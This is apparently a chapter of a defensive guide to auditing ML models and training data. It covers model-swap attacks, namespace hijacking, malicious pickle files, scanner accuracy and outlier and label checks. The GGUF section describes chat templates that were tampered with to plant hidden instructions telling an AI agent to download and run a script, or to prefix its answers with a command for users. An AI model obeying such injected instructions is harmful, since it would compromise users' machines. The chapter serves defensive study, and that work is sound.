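Hawkins, in *Becoming the trainer*, describes attacks that IBM's X-Force Red team has carried out for clients who hired it to test their defences. In one, the attacker used an account with only read access to Amazon SageMaker, a platform for training and running models, to replace a model there. This worked because the account could also write to the storage bucket where SageMaker kept the model files. An audit that listed only the people who can edit the model registry would have missed this account.

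Other attacks went through the training process. An attacker with a stolen token for the code repository edited a project file, and the training platform fetched the new version and ran it. That gave the attacker control of a training machine. Hawkins often finds passwords for registries and data stores on such machines. Another attacker found a registry password in plain text in a notebook, a document for writing and running code. Write access to a training job can therefore give an attacker write access to the model, the data and several other systems.

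The audit has to follow these indirect routes. Suppose the access rules for the traffic-sign bucket name a single writer, the automated job that publishes releases:

| Route to the weights | Who can use it |
|---|---|
| The release job's script | Six developers who can change the main code branch |
| The bucket's access rules | Two cloud administrators |
| A copy of the job's token, left in a notebook | Everyone who can open the notebook |

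The access rules list one writer, but at least eight people can change the weights. The audit should record what each token can write or delete, who holds it and when it expires. It should also test the rules by trying to upload a harmless file from an account that should not have write access.

Logs can show whether anyone has used these routes. Hawkins looks for a single account that lists the models, downloads one and uploads a replacement within 24 hours, all from the same network address. A legitimate release job may do the same, so the team has to specify the expected jobs in the search.

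### Who controls the name

Programs usually find a bucket or model by name, so whoever controls the name controls what the programs download. Bucket names are traditionally unique across all of a provider's customers. *The Global Namespace Risk*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an attacker who deletes a victim's bucket, creates one with the same name in another account, and then receives data meant for the victim. The audit therefore has to list who can delete a bucket as well as who can write to it.

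Amazon's cloud division, AWS, began offering a remedy in March 2026. According to AWS's *Namespaces for general purpose buckets*, a customer can create buckets in a reserved namespace, where no other account can ever re-create them. Customers must opt in, and AWS notes in a blog post that the name of a deleted ordinary bucket still returns to the shared pool.

A model's address on Hugging Face combines its author's name with the model's name, as in `SignLab/base-model`. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that after an author deletes their account, anyone can register the author's name and upload a different model at the old address. They did this with models still listed in the catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. When they deployed the models from those catalogues, their own code ran on the cloud machines. They also found thousands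 of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could claim.

Vulnerable models are harder to spot after they have been transferred. If SignLab transfers its model to another organisation, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name, so everything continues to work. If SignLab then deletes its account and an attacker registers the name, the redirect stops and users get the attacker's model without any interruption.

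An audit script can request each model's address without following redirects. A "307" response means the model has moved, and the script should check whether the old author still exists. A "404" may mean the name is free, although Hugging Face's *Repository Settings* explains that outsiders also get one for a private repository. Once an attacker has taken the name, the address works normally again and this test won't detect the takeover. The team should therefore pin the exact revision or keep its own copy of the model, as Saraf and Balassiano recommend. They also advise searching the team's code for model names, including in comments and default settings.

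Google now scans its catalogue daily and blocks deployment of models whose authors have disappeared. The code-sharing site GitHub also lets anyone take an organisation's old name, but GitHub's *Renaming an organization* lists exceptions. One is that GitHub permanently retires the combined owner and repository name of a public repository cloned more than 100 times in the week before the renaming. A base model from a little-used repository would not have that protection.

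### The gap between check and use

An attacker can change or replace a file after it passes the check but before the server loads it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, and the attacker may need only a second or two.

Hadad (2026), in *Pickle in the Middle*, demonstrated this against Google's Python library for Vertex AI. Unless the user chose a bucket, the library built a predictable name from the project's ID and region. If a bucket with that name existed, the library uploaded the model there without checking who owned it. An attacker who knew the project ID could create the bucket first and receive the upload. In Hadad's test, a program replaced the model 1.4 seconds after the victim uploaded it, and Google's service read the replacement about a second later. Checking the victim's own copy would not have revealed the replacement. Google fixed the flaw in two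 steps, in March and April 2026, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that Unit 42 found no sign of its use in real attacks.

Four remedies narrow the gap:

| Remedy | What it prevents or detects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only mount | Changes by the program that uses the model | Changes by anyone with another route to the same storage |
| Content-addressed storage | A different file at the same address | Changes to the address in the configuration |
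| Verification at load time | Any change before the check | Changes after the check |
| Repeated verification | Changes still present at the next check | Changes that someone makes and reverses between checks |

A read-only mount lets a program read storage but blocks writes through that mount. Kliukovkin uses one for the model server in his design, but other programs that share the storage may still be able to write to it. Write access can also depend on the type of storage. According to Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026), its mounting tool mounts models and datasets read-only but storage buckets with write access.

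In content-addressed storage, a file's address contains its digest, so a changed file needs a new address. Kubernetes, a system for running programs on many servers, can mount packaged models from such addresses, but the address must use the digest itself rather than a label such as "latest". Kliukovkin found that a 140-gigabyte model mounted this way was ready to make predictions in 11.7 seconds when the server already had a copy, compared with 40.7 minutes when the server had to download it from a bucket. The first start on a new server took about 76 minutes with the packaged model, compared with 39 minutes from the bucket.

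Verification at load time works best when the program opens the file once and uses that open file for both the check and the load. Snyk's *Safe Path Handling* explains that an open file stays the same file whatever happens to its name. This prevents an attacker from swapping in another file after the check, but someone with write access can still change the open file's contents. It is safest to copy the data somewhere only the loading program can write, then check and load the copy. In the setup Kliukovkin describes, the model server can also restart without a new check, because the check runs in a separate preparatory step that Kubernetes doesn't repeat when only the server restarts.

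Repeated verification can miss an attacker who swaps the file, waits for the server to load it and then puts the original back. The file's ctime can help reveal this. *INODE(7)* defines ctime as the time when a file's contents, owner, group or mode last changed. Ordinary users can't set it to a value of their choice, so an unexpected new ctime is a reason to investigate even when the digest matches. Routine maintenance can also change ctime, and root can falsify it by changing the system clock. If the investigation finds a swap, the team has to restart the server from a verified file, because restoring the file on disk doesn't change the weights already in memory.

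## Scanning model files for hidden code

The third check looks for code that the publisher put in the model file on purpose. A file with such code can still match its published digest, carry a valid signature and sit in a folder that nobody else can write to. The check has to run before any program loads the file, because loading a file in Python's pickle format can be enough to run the code inside it.

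### Why opening a pickle file can run code

A trained model in memory is a structure of linked objects. Python's pickle module saves the model by writing instructions for rebuilding those objects. To load the file, a small interpreter inside Python carries out the instructions in order and keeps intermediate results on a stack, from which it removes the most recently added item first.

These are the main instructions for rebuilding an empty ordered dictionary. PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, often stores a model's named weights in this type of object:

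```
GLOBAL 'collections OrderedDict'
EMPTY_TUPLE
REDUCE
STOP
```

`GLOBAL` imports something by name, here the type `OrderedDict`. `EMPTY_TUPLE` puts an empty tuple of arguments on the stack, `REDUCE` calls the imported item with those arguments, and `STOP` returns the result. The format allows imports and calls because programmers can define new types of object, and the file has to name the code that rebuilds them. But the format doesn't restrict which names a file can use, so a file can also make Python call a function that runs commands on the computer. The commands run with the permissions of whoever opened the file, and the model may still load and work normally.

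*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have found malicious pickle models on Hugging Face that gather details about the machine, steal passwords and keys, or let the attacker control the machine remotely.

Safer formats exist, but pickle is still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were less than a year old and had more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle files in 929 (9.3%). Kellas and colleagues had found a much higher share, about 44.9%, in March 2025. They included popular repositories of every age and identified formats by file extension alone. A team that builds on an older base model is therefore more than 9.3% likely to encounter a pickle file.

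Pickle files also turn up beside weights in safer formats. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) points out that the popular Transformers library automatically saves its training settings in a pickle file called `training_args.bin`. Kellas and colleagues found pickled training settings beside fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1, even though the developers had released the original models in a safer format. The audit should therefore scan every file in a download.

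### How scanners judge a file

A static scanner reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them. The simplest kind has a list of forbidden functions and flags any file that imports one. ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, mainly works this way. But nobody can list every potentially harmful function in every Python library. When Kellas and colleagues tested ModelScan, it missed nine malicious models, five of which used functions not on its list.

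Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, has a list of allowed functions and flags everything else. The company's article *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* sets strict conditions for adding an item to the list: it must not be able to run code, read or change parts of other objects, retrieve other functions, or open another saved object. Such a list can block new attacks, but it also flags harmless files that use anything unfamiliar. PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on uploaded models, combines a list of allowed functions with a list of banned ones.

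A scanner that relies on lists of function names checks which functions a file names, but not how the file uses them. Python's `getattr`, for example, looks up a named part of an object. Harmless models from YOLO, a family of image-recognition models, use it to rebuild one of their components, but an attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function. The scanner has to treat the harmless and malicious files the same way.

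Qin and colleagues built a scanner, also called DITTO, that traces what the file would do:

1. It lets the library that would normally open the model find the pickle data, so that both examine the same bytes.
2. It follows the instructions on an imitation of Python's interpreter. When an instruction would import, call or alter something outside a list of safe items, DITTO records the step and puts a placeholder on the stack.
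3. It works backwards from each sensitive step and keeps only the steps that fed into it. On average, this cuts 2,995 steps to 404.
4. A language model reads the remaining steps and judges whether they fit the normal rebuilding of a model.

DITTO reduced the 258 steps in one malicious file to two. Those two steps import `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code, and call it on text from the file.

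ModelTracer opens each model file and monitors the system calls made as it loads. It missed 40 of the 84 malicious models in the PickleBall test, partly because it did not treat reading or writing files as suspicious. Anyone who uses this method needs an isolated machine, since any malicious code in the file will run.

### Loaders that refuse unknown functions

People can ignore a scanner's warning, but a restricted loader imports only the functions on its allowed list when it opens a file. PyTorch has included one, the weights-only loader, since version 1.13 and has used it by default since version 2.6. Its list contains little more than what PyTorch needs to rebuild weights.

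PickleBall is a restricted loader with a separate list for each machine-learning library. To make a list, it analyses the library's source code and works out which types of object the library's models can contain and which functions rebuild them. This took a median of 14 seconds per library. Kellas and colleagues compared it with three other tools on 84 malicious models and 252 harmless ones from 16 libraries:

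| Tool | Method | Malicious models caught (of 84) | Harmless models flagged or refused (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | List of forbidden functions | 75 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | Watching the file open | 44 | 0 |
| PyTorch weights-only loader | One list of allowed functions | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | A list for each library | 84 | 51 |

Both loaders stopped every attack but refused many harmless models, mostly from a few libraries. PyTorch's loader refused every model from four libraries and opened every model from the other twelve. PickleBall opened more models from those four but still refused 36 of the 51 from YOLOv11. Teams should therefore test a loader on models from the libraries they use, because the refusal rate for those models could be far higher or lower than the overall rate.

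In a larger sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, 219 (15.4%) contained a model that PyTorch's restricted loader would reject. Some libraries avoid these rejections by turning the restricted loader off. Flair, a language-processing library, does this in its own code, so its users lose the protection without choosing to. An audit can search the team's code and its model-loading libraries for `weights_only=False`, the setting that turns the restricted loader off.

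Blocking 84 known attacks doesn't prove that a loader is secure. Kellas and colleagues note that an attacker might combine allowed functions into something harmful, although they knew of no such attack on either loader.

### Formats that hold only data

The safetensors format avoids the problem by storing only the weights and a header that gives the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers. The loader reads the numbers into memory without having to call any function named in the file. But the file doesn't contain the program that uses the weights, so the team has to get that program elsewhere and review any code that comes with the model.

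A model file that looks like plain data can still run code if the library that loads it is flawed. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examines Keras and Skops, two libraries that describe whole models in JSON, a text format. Both libraries advertised protections against malicious files, but the study found six flaws that let a file run code when someone opened it. In four of them, the library turned names in the JSON text into real Python functions without checking them properly. The other two involved older file types that bypassed the protections. The maintainers have since fixed all six.

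A setting with a reassuring name can make users less careful. Digregorio and colleagues asked 53 people with experience of loading or sharing models how comfortable they would be running Keras code. The average comfort rating rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10 when the code included the setting `safe_mode=True`, and the number worried about hidden code fell from 44 to 8. Google's security team had told the researchers that it no longer considered this setting reliable enough to count as a security barrier. For any format, an auditor should check whether the loader can look up and call functions named in the file.

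### How often scanners are wrong

*Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, August 2026) reports a test that researchers at eBay ran on three free scanners. They generated 170 files and grouped copies and variants into 145 families, so that near-duplicates would not count twice. Seventy families were malicious, 65 were harmless, and ten contained damaged files with no correct answer. This left 135 families for measuring accuracy.

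| Scanner | Malicious families flagged (of 70) | Harmless families flagged (of 65) | Families with no answer (of 135) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan 0.8.6 | 22 | 0 | 68 |
| ModelAudit 0.2.52 | 70 | 60 | 0 |
| Fickling 0.1.12 | 60 | 50 | 25 |

Every verdict ModelScan gave was correct, so it scores perfectly on the usual measures of accuracy. But it reached a verdict on only 67 of the 135 families (49.6%), and 48 of the undecided families were malicious. Whether those 48 are blocked depends on how the release gate treats an unfinished scan.

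ModelAudit has the opposite problem. It flagged every malicious family, but it also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones, so it barely distinguished the two. Lan and colleagues traced the false alarms to files with custom objects, which Python can rebuild only by calling functions. ModelAudit flagged these files because they could run functions, but the benchmark classified files by whether they did any harm. The harmless files were synthetic and most of them contained custom objects, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary models will probably differ.

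Flagging a file if any of the three scanners flags it did not improve on ModelAudit alone, because ModelAudit already caught all 70 malicious families and the other two scanners could not cancel its false alarms. A second scanner is more useful as a backup for files the first leaves undecided. ModelAudit and Fickling each flagged all 48 malicious families that ModelScan had left undecided, though ModelAudit also flagged all 20 undecided harmless ones.

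Qin and colleagues tested DITTO and three other scanners mostly on real models, 959 harmless and 92 malicious. They reused the PickleBall collection after finding that one of its supposedly malicious files was harmless. The error rates below cover only the files each scanner could read.

| Scanner | Files read (of 1,051) | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed | Average time per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
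| ModelScan | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 s |
| PickleScan | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 s |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 s |
| DITTO | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% | 4.21 s |

DITTO's advantage is large, but its developers also assembled the test. Researchers keep finding malicious files that scanners miss, and nine of the test's 92 malicious files came from Qin and colleagues, who had made them to demonstrate such gaps.

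The results also depend on the language model used for the final judgement, which was DeepSeek-V4-Flash for the figures in the table. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, all of which were demonstrations that did no real damage, for example by printing a message. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. Anyone who changes the language model should repeat the test. A person should also read the recorded steps before acting on an alarm, because in 7 of DITTO's 20 false alarms over three runs, the language model's output described harmless behaviour but labelled the file malicious.

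*Detecting AI Pickling* (Nice, 2026), a study for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, examined whether a company could rely on static scanning to decide which outside models to admit to its registry. Nice tested four tools on clean and tampered files saved in three different ways. Some tools flagged harmless models, and others missed tampered files in particular formats. He concluded that a pass/fail rule based on one tool is "brittle".

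### Why reports on Fickling disagree

Trail of Bits reports that Fickling passed 99% of clean files and caught every malicious one. Qin and colleagues found that it flagged 99.5% of clean files, and in the eBay test it flagged all 50 harmless families it judged. Ohayon and colleagues got results in between, with Fickling passing 85.7% of clean files in their own collection and 57.1% in the PickleBall collection. Those percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of files in the full collections, so they probably exclude files that Fickling couldn't read.

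Different settings probably explain most of the disagreement. Trail of Bits' *Relishing new Fickling features for securing ML systems* (2024) describes a general analysis that looks for several warning signs and grades each file by severity. The 99% figure comes from a separate list of allowed imports for machine-learning files. Trail of Bits built that list from the harmless imports it found in 3,000 pickle files from the top Hugging Face repositories. Qin and colleagues attribute their result to Fickling's default list, which allows only a few basic Python types such as `set` and `bool`. Real models usually import something from PyTorch or another library, so Fickling flags nearly all of them under the default list.

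The test files also differed. Trail of Bits took its clean files from public Hugging Face repositories, the same source it had used to build its list, so the list was likely to include their imports. It made the malicious files by inserting code into clean ones. The eBay researchers made their own harmless files and included many custom objects, which a list based on popular models would be less likely to cover.

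Researchers also have to turn a scanner's graded warnings into a yes or no, and how they do this can affect the results more than which scanner they use. Kellas and colleagues counted 16 of their 252 harmless models as flagged by ModelScan. Ohayon and colleagues tested almost the same collection but counted any reported issue as a detection, so ModelScan flagged every harmless model.

Version differences may also contribute, but nobody can tell how much because Trail of Bits does not say which version it tested. None of the three later studies gives a separate result for the machine-learning list, so the developer's own test is still the only evidence for the 99% figure. A team can check whether the figure holds for its own use by running the scanner, with the settings it plans to use, on a few dozen models it already trusts.

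### What a "Safe" label on Hugging Face means

Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded models and displays the most severe result. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded 11 test files, with the company's permission, to see how well this works:

| Files | Labelled "Unsafe" | Labelled "Safe" | No final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 malicious | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 harmless | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The two malicious files with a "Safe" label were in the Skops format, which none of the scanners supported. One scanner reported "No issue" for them and another reported "not a model", and Hugging Face's system treated both results as safe. The two harmless files with an "Unsafe" label were Keras models with a layer that can hold custom code, but the code in these models did nothing.

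Eleven files are too few to estimate an error rate, but Qin and colleagues found the same tendency to false alarms in a larger sample. Of 8,859 pickle files with a Hugging Face scan result, 2,998 were labeled "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found them harmless. Most were YOLO models that used `getattr` in the ordinary way.

An auditor should therefore read the individual results as well as the label, and check that at least one scanner supports the file's format. Many users probably read only the label. In the survey by Digregorio and colleagues, 39 of 53 respondents said they would feel more comfortable loading models from a site that scans them.

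### Scanning the traffic-sign base model

Suppose the traffic-sign team's base model comes as two pickle files, `pytorch_model.bin` and `training_args.bin`. The check could go like this:

1. The team looks for a safetensors version from the same publisher. If there is one, the team uses it and deletes both pickle files. In this example there isn't.
2. The team deletes `training_args.bin`, because it contains only the publisher's training settings and nobody needs it for fine-tuning.
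3. A scanner examines `pytorch_model.bin` without opening it. It reports ordinary PyTorch imports and one use of `getattr`.
4. PyTorch's weights-only loader refuses the file because `getattr` is not on its list.
5. Someone reads the instructions around `getattr` and finds that it retrieves a layer's standard method for making predictions. Qin and colleagues found the same harmless use in a real YOLO model.
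6. The team opens the file on an isolated machine with no network connection and no passwords, saves the weights in the safetensors format, and copies only that file to the training machine.

The team records the digests of both files and the conversion program, as it would when compressing a model. Loading the weights from the converted file can't run any code that was in the pickle file. A backdoor in the weights would survive the conversion, because the numbers are the same.

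If the loader blocks a file and nobody can explain why the file needs the blocked function, the team should choose another base model. Turning the loader off to get past the error would remove the protection when the team most needs it.

### Malicious models in the GGUF format

In the largest search for malicious models in late 2026, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November. Düzgün (2026) reports in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the scan found five malicious models, all in GGUF, the format for compressed models. The models had 2,428 downloads. Düzgün counts these as victims in the title but notes that one person can download a model several times.

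Programs that open GGUF files read data from them and don't run pickle instructions, so the attackers used parts of the file that most users never see. A GGUF file contains, in order, a header, a table of general information about the model, a table listing each block of weights, padding, and the weights. An audit should examine at least two places.

One is the chat template, a small program stored in the table of general information. It converts each conversation into the exact text the model receives, and it can add instructions that never appear in the chat window. In three of the malicious models, a certain phrase caused the template to add an instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. In the other two, the template added an instruction to begin each answer with a command for the user to run. The audit should compare the template with the one the original developer published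 and have someone explain every difference. Models in the safetensors and PyTorch formats need this check too, although they keep the template in a separate file.

The other place to hide code is the end of the file. The tables record where the last block of weights ends, and programs ignore anything after that point. Two of the models had a Windows program there that would let an attacker control the computer. An audit can calculate where the weights should end and compare the result with the length of the file. It should flag any extra data, even if antivirus software finds nothing, because one of the hidden programs was compressed and had no recognisable signature. The safetensors loader also makes this comparison and rejects a file with extra bytes.

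Malspark's free tool, `gguf-radar`, checks both places and can rebuild a clean file with the same weights. Promptfoo's *open sourcing modelaudit* lists GGUF among the formats ModelAudit supports. But the eBay test left out GGUF, so its figures don't show how well ModelAudit performs on these files.

The attack also shows why one scan at the time of upload is not enough. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that the attacker uploaded the two models with the hidden program on 22 and 24 November, but Düzgün reports that their templates became malicious only on 26 November. A team that checked the templates before then would have found nothing wrong. Teams therefore need to scan each new revision or pin one that they have already scanned.

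Removing a model from one site doesn't remove copies on other sites. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German news report, found that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but one of the files was still available under a different name on Ollama, another site for sharing models. KIberblick identified the file without downloading it by matching the SHA-256 digest listed on Ollama to that of the malicious file.

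### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Five malicious repositories among more than three million is a very low rate, and this affects how anyone should interpret a scanner's alarms. Faisal gives the number of GGUF repositories in the Malspark scan as 226,310. Suppose someone checked each of them with a scanner that caught all five malicious ones and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the rest, as DITTO did with pickle files:

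- False alarms: 0.7% of 226,305 ≈ 1,584
- True alarms: 5
- Share of alarms that are true: 5 / 1,589 ≈ 0.3%

Only about one alarm in 318 would be real. At 15 minutes per alarm, one person would need about ten weeks of full-time work to investigate them all. These figures are only illustrative, because the 0.7% rate comes from another format and DITTO doesn't scan GGUF files. They also depend on Malspark having found every malicious model.

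With the same error rates, 93% of DITTO's alarms in its own test were true, because 92 of the 1,051 files were malicious. Almost all of the difference between 93% and 0.3% comes from how rare attacks are. Published tests usually contain a large share of malicious files because researchers need enough of them to measure detection, so the share of true alarms in a test is a poor guide to the share in ordinary use.

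False alarms are a much smaller burden for a single team than for a site that hosts millions of models. If the traffic-sign team scans 20 new files a year, a 0.7% false-positive rate would produce one false alarm about every seven years, and PickleScan's 28.7% would produce about six a year. Most alarms on well-known models will still be false, but there will be few enough that someone on the team can read the file's instructions each time.

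## Screening training data for outliers, wrong labels and class imbalance

The fourth check screens the team's training data for broken records, photographs that don't belong, wrong labels and classes with too few examples. Most of the problems it finds will be accidental. Several of its methods flag many harmless items, so a person should review the results before anyone deletes anything.

### Format, missing values and duplicates

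The easiest checks compare the data with a schema, a written description of what every record must contain. For the traffic-sign data, the schema could require 40,000 records, each with a unique identifier, an image file that opens, a minimum size and one of the ten class names. Free tools such as Great Expectations and TensorFlow Data Validation can check such rules automatically. The script should also compare class sizes with those in the previous release, because a class can lose a third of its photographs while every remaining record still satisfies the schema.

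Missing values rarely occur at random, so the script should count them separately for each class, source and date. For example, a camera that often fails at night may lose only 2% of all photographs but most of those taken at night. In *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to use the other columns to predict which values were missing in 398 public census tables. For 91% of the columns with gaps, the predictions scored above 0.9 out of 1 on F1, a measure lowered by both false alarms and missed cases.

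Exact duplicates have the same digest, so they are easy to find. If two identical photographs have different labels, at least one label is wrong. Many tools find near-duplicates with a perceptual hash, a short value designed to change little or not at all when someone resizes or recompresses an image.

### Overlap between training and test data

An example that appears in both the training and the test set makes the model look better than it is, because the model may have memorized the answer. RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned documents that researchers use to compare document classifiers. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, found that about 35.2% of its test documents had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set.

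The 35.2% overlap depends on what counts as a near-duplicate. Larson and Leach counted two copies of the same form with different details filled in, because a document's type depends mostly on its layout. Perceptual hashing misses many such pairs, and scanner noise can give two scans of the same page different hashes. Larson and Leach therefore used CLIP, a model trained on images and text, to turn every page into a list of 512 numbers. For each test page, they found the ten training pages with the most similar numbers, then compared the images and text of each pair in detail. On 1,472 pairs that they had judged by hand, this method found 82.9% of the true matches and raised no false alarms, so the real overlap is probably higher than 35.2%.

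A simple text-only classifier scored 88.9% on the full test set and 84.7% on the test pages with no match in training. The separate validation set had almost the same overlap, so another random split would not have helped. The team has to group related photographs first and put each whole group into one set, as in the German road-sign collection, where photographs of the same physical sign are kept together.

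### Digests for a dataset

The team can hash a dataset as it does a model, by listing each photograph's digest and label in a manifest and hashing the manifest. The records need a fixed order, because reordering them would change the manifest's digest. The manifest should show whether each photograph is for training or testing. If the team makes one manifest before cleaning and another after, a later auditor can compare them to see which records changed.

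Publishers of very large image datasets often release only a list of web addresses. A digest of that list verifies the addresses but not the images. The owner of a website can replace a picture at any time. If a domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put different images at the old addresses, much as an attacker can register an abandoned author name on Hugging Face. Anyone who downloads the dataset after such a change will get the replacements instead of the original images.

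A publisher can prevent this by listing a digest for every image. The download program then rejects any image that doesn't match, including those that a website has harmlessly recompressed. If the list has no digests, the team should download everything once, hash its copy and train only on that copy. As with a pinned model, the first download remains unprotected.

### Outlier scores for a single measurement

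An outlier is a data point far from the rest by some stated measure. When the measure is a single number, such as a photograph's brightness or file size, three simple rules are common.

The z-score is the number of standard deviations between a value and the average:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

The median-based score replaces both quantities with medians. MAD is the median distance of the values from their own median, and the constant 0.6745 makes the score comparable to z for normally distributed data:

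M = 0.6745 × (x − median) / MAD

The interquartile rule flags any value below Q1 − 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1) or above Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1), where the quartiles Q1 and Q3 mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the values.

All three flag some perfectly good data. If brightness followed a normal distribution and all 40,000 photographs were fine, the usual cut-offs would give these results:

| Rule | Clean photographs flagged (of 40,000) | Main weakness |
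|---|---|---|
| \|z\| above 3 | 108 | Extreme values distort the average and standard deviation |
| \|M\| above 3.5 | 19 | Fails if more than half of the values are identical, because MAD is then zero |
| Interquartile rule | 279 | Flags many good values in large datasets |

A flagged photograph is therefore worth checking but may have nothing wrong with it. If 20 broken photographs also had z-scores beyond 3, they would make up only 16% of the 128 flags. Checking all 128 would take about an hour at 30 seconds each.

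The z-score can miss outliers in small groups. Suppose ten photographs have brightness values of 48, 49, 49, 50, 50, 51, 51, 52, 52 and 250. The last value is obviously wrong, but it raises the average to 70.2 and the standard deviation to 59.9, so its z-score is just under 3. The median-based score for the same value is about 90, and the interquartile rule flags anything above 56.5. No value in a group of ten can have a z-score above 3, and the smallest class in the traffic-sign test set has exactly ten photographs.

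The median-based score is the best default for a single measurement. The z-score is adequate for large groups with a roughly normal distribution, but real measurements are often skewed, and the number of false alarms can then differ greatly from 108.

### Outlier scores for images and text

Comparing images pixel by pixel is a poor way to judge whether their content is similar. Moving a stop sign slightly to the left changes thousands of pixels, while a stop sign and a speed-limit sign against the same grey sky may have mostly similar pixels. Images are usually compared by feature vectors instead, which are the numbers a trained model computes just before its final answer. Images with similar content tend to have similar vectors. Text also needs to be compared this way, because two sentences can share most of their words and mean opposite things.

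Applying the z-score to each feature separately would flag far too many images. With 512 independent, normally distributed features, about 75% of clean images would have at least one z-score beyond ±3. Two other methods use the features together.

The nearest-neighbour method scores each image by the distance from its vector to the k-th closest vector, where k might be 10. A photograph of a hedge mislabelled "stop" would probably be far from every real stop sign. The team should run this within each class, because otherwise a rare but valid type of sign could look like an outlier. The method can miss a group of more than k odd images that resemble one another, since each has close neighbours within the group.

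An isolation forest measures how easily random cuts separate an image from the rest. It picks a feature at random, cuts the data at a random value of that feature, and repeats this within each part until each image is alone or the cuts reach a set limit. Unusual images tend to end up alone after fewer cuts. The forest averages the number of cuts over many such trees, often 100, and computes

score = 2^(−average cuts / c),

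where c is the average number expected for a sample of that size. For the common sample size of 256, c is about 10.2. An image that takes four cuts on average scores 0.76, and one that takes 10.2 scores 0.5.

Nearest-neighbour distance is usually the better first choice for image vectors, because a reviewer can look at a flagged image beside its closest neighbours. Comparing every pair of 40,000 images takes about 800 million comparisons, which an ordinary computer can handle. An isolation forest is faster on very large datasets and suits tables whose columns have different units. With either method, the team must decide how many images to flag. Flagging the most unusual 1% will return 400 images whether or not anything is wrong with them.

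### Finding wrong labels with confident learning

A clear photograph of a speed-limit sign with the label "stop" may not look unusual at all until someone compares it with its label. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a widely used method for finding such errors, which the free program cleanlab carries out:

1. Split the training data into four parts. Train a model on three of them, use it to predict the labels in the fourth, and repeat until every photograph has a prediction from a model that never saw it.
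2. For each class, take all photographs with that label and average the probabilities that the models gave to that class. This average is the class's threshold.
3. For each photograph, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, choose the one with the highest probability. If there are none, leave the photograph out of the count.
4. Flag the photograph if the chosen class differs from its label.
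5. Sort the flagged photographs by how much more probable another class is than the given label, and have a person check them in that order.

The separate thresholds matter when classes have very different sizes. Suppose the threshold is 0.90 for "stop", a large class, and 0.50 for "tunnel", a small class that the model predicts with less confidence. A photograph labelled "stop" gets a probability of 0.35 for "stop" and 0.60 for "tunnel". The method flags it because only "tunnel" reaches its threshold. If a photograph labelled "tunnel" gets 0.60 for "stop" and 0.35 for "tunnel", neither class reaches its threshold and the method doesn't flag it. A simpler rule that flags any photograph whose label differs from the most probable class would flag this one too, even though the model may only be biased towards the larger class.

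Counting the flagged photographs for each pair of given and suggested labels can also reveal badly defined classes. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the method most often assigned photographs labelled "projectile" to "missile" (645 images). A missile is a projectile, so the two classes overlap, and correcting labels one by one would not fix that.

The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, but labellers make more mistakes on blurred or distant signs. The method could also miss the 200 stickered photographs, because each model would train on about 150 of them and might learn to associate the sticker with the false label.

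### How often label checks are wrong

Northcutt and colleagues tested the method by changing 20% or 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Of the labels it flagged, 67% to 78% were wrong, and it found 84% to 91% of all the wrong labels.

Results on naturally occurring errors vary much more. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied confident learning to ten well-known datasets and showed flagged items to five people each. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average, 51% of the flags were right:

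| Dataset | Content | Flags checked | Labels found wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs | 275 | 54 | 20% |
| ImageNet | Photographs | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% |
| 20news | Online discussion posts | 93 | 82 | 88% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 307 | 275 | 90% |

By contrast, *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports that 92% to 97% of the flags on CIFAR-10 were correct. Much of the difference probably comes from how common the errors were, since a larger share of flags will be false when real problems are rare, as with scanners for malicious files. The 2026 study used versions of CIFAR-10 with many wrong labels, up to 60% in one case, while the 2021 study confirmed errors in only 0.54% of the original test labels. On two collections of food photographs, 46% to 80% of the flags were correct.

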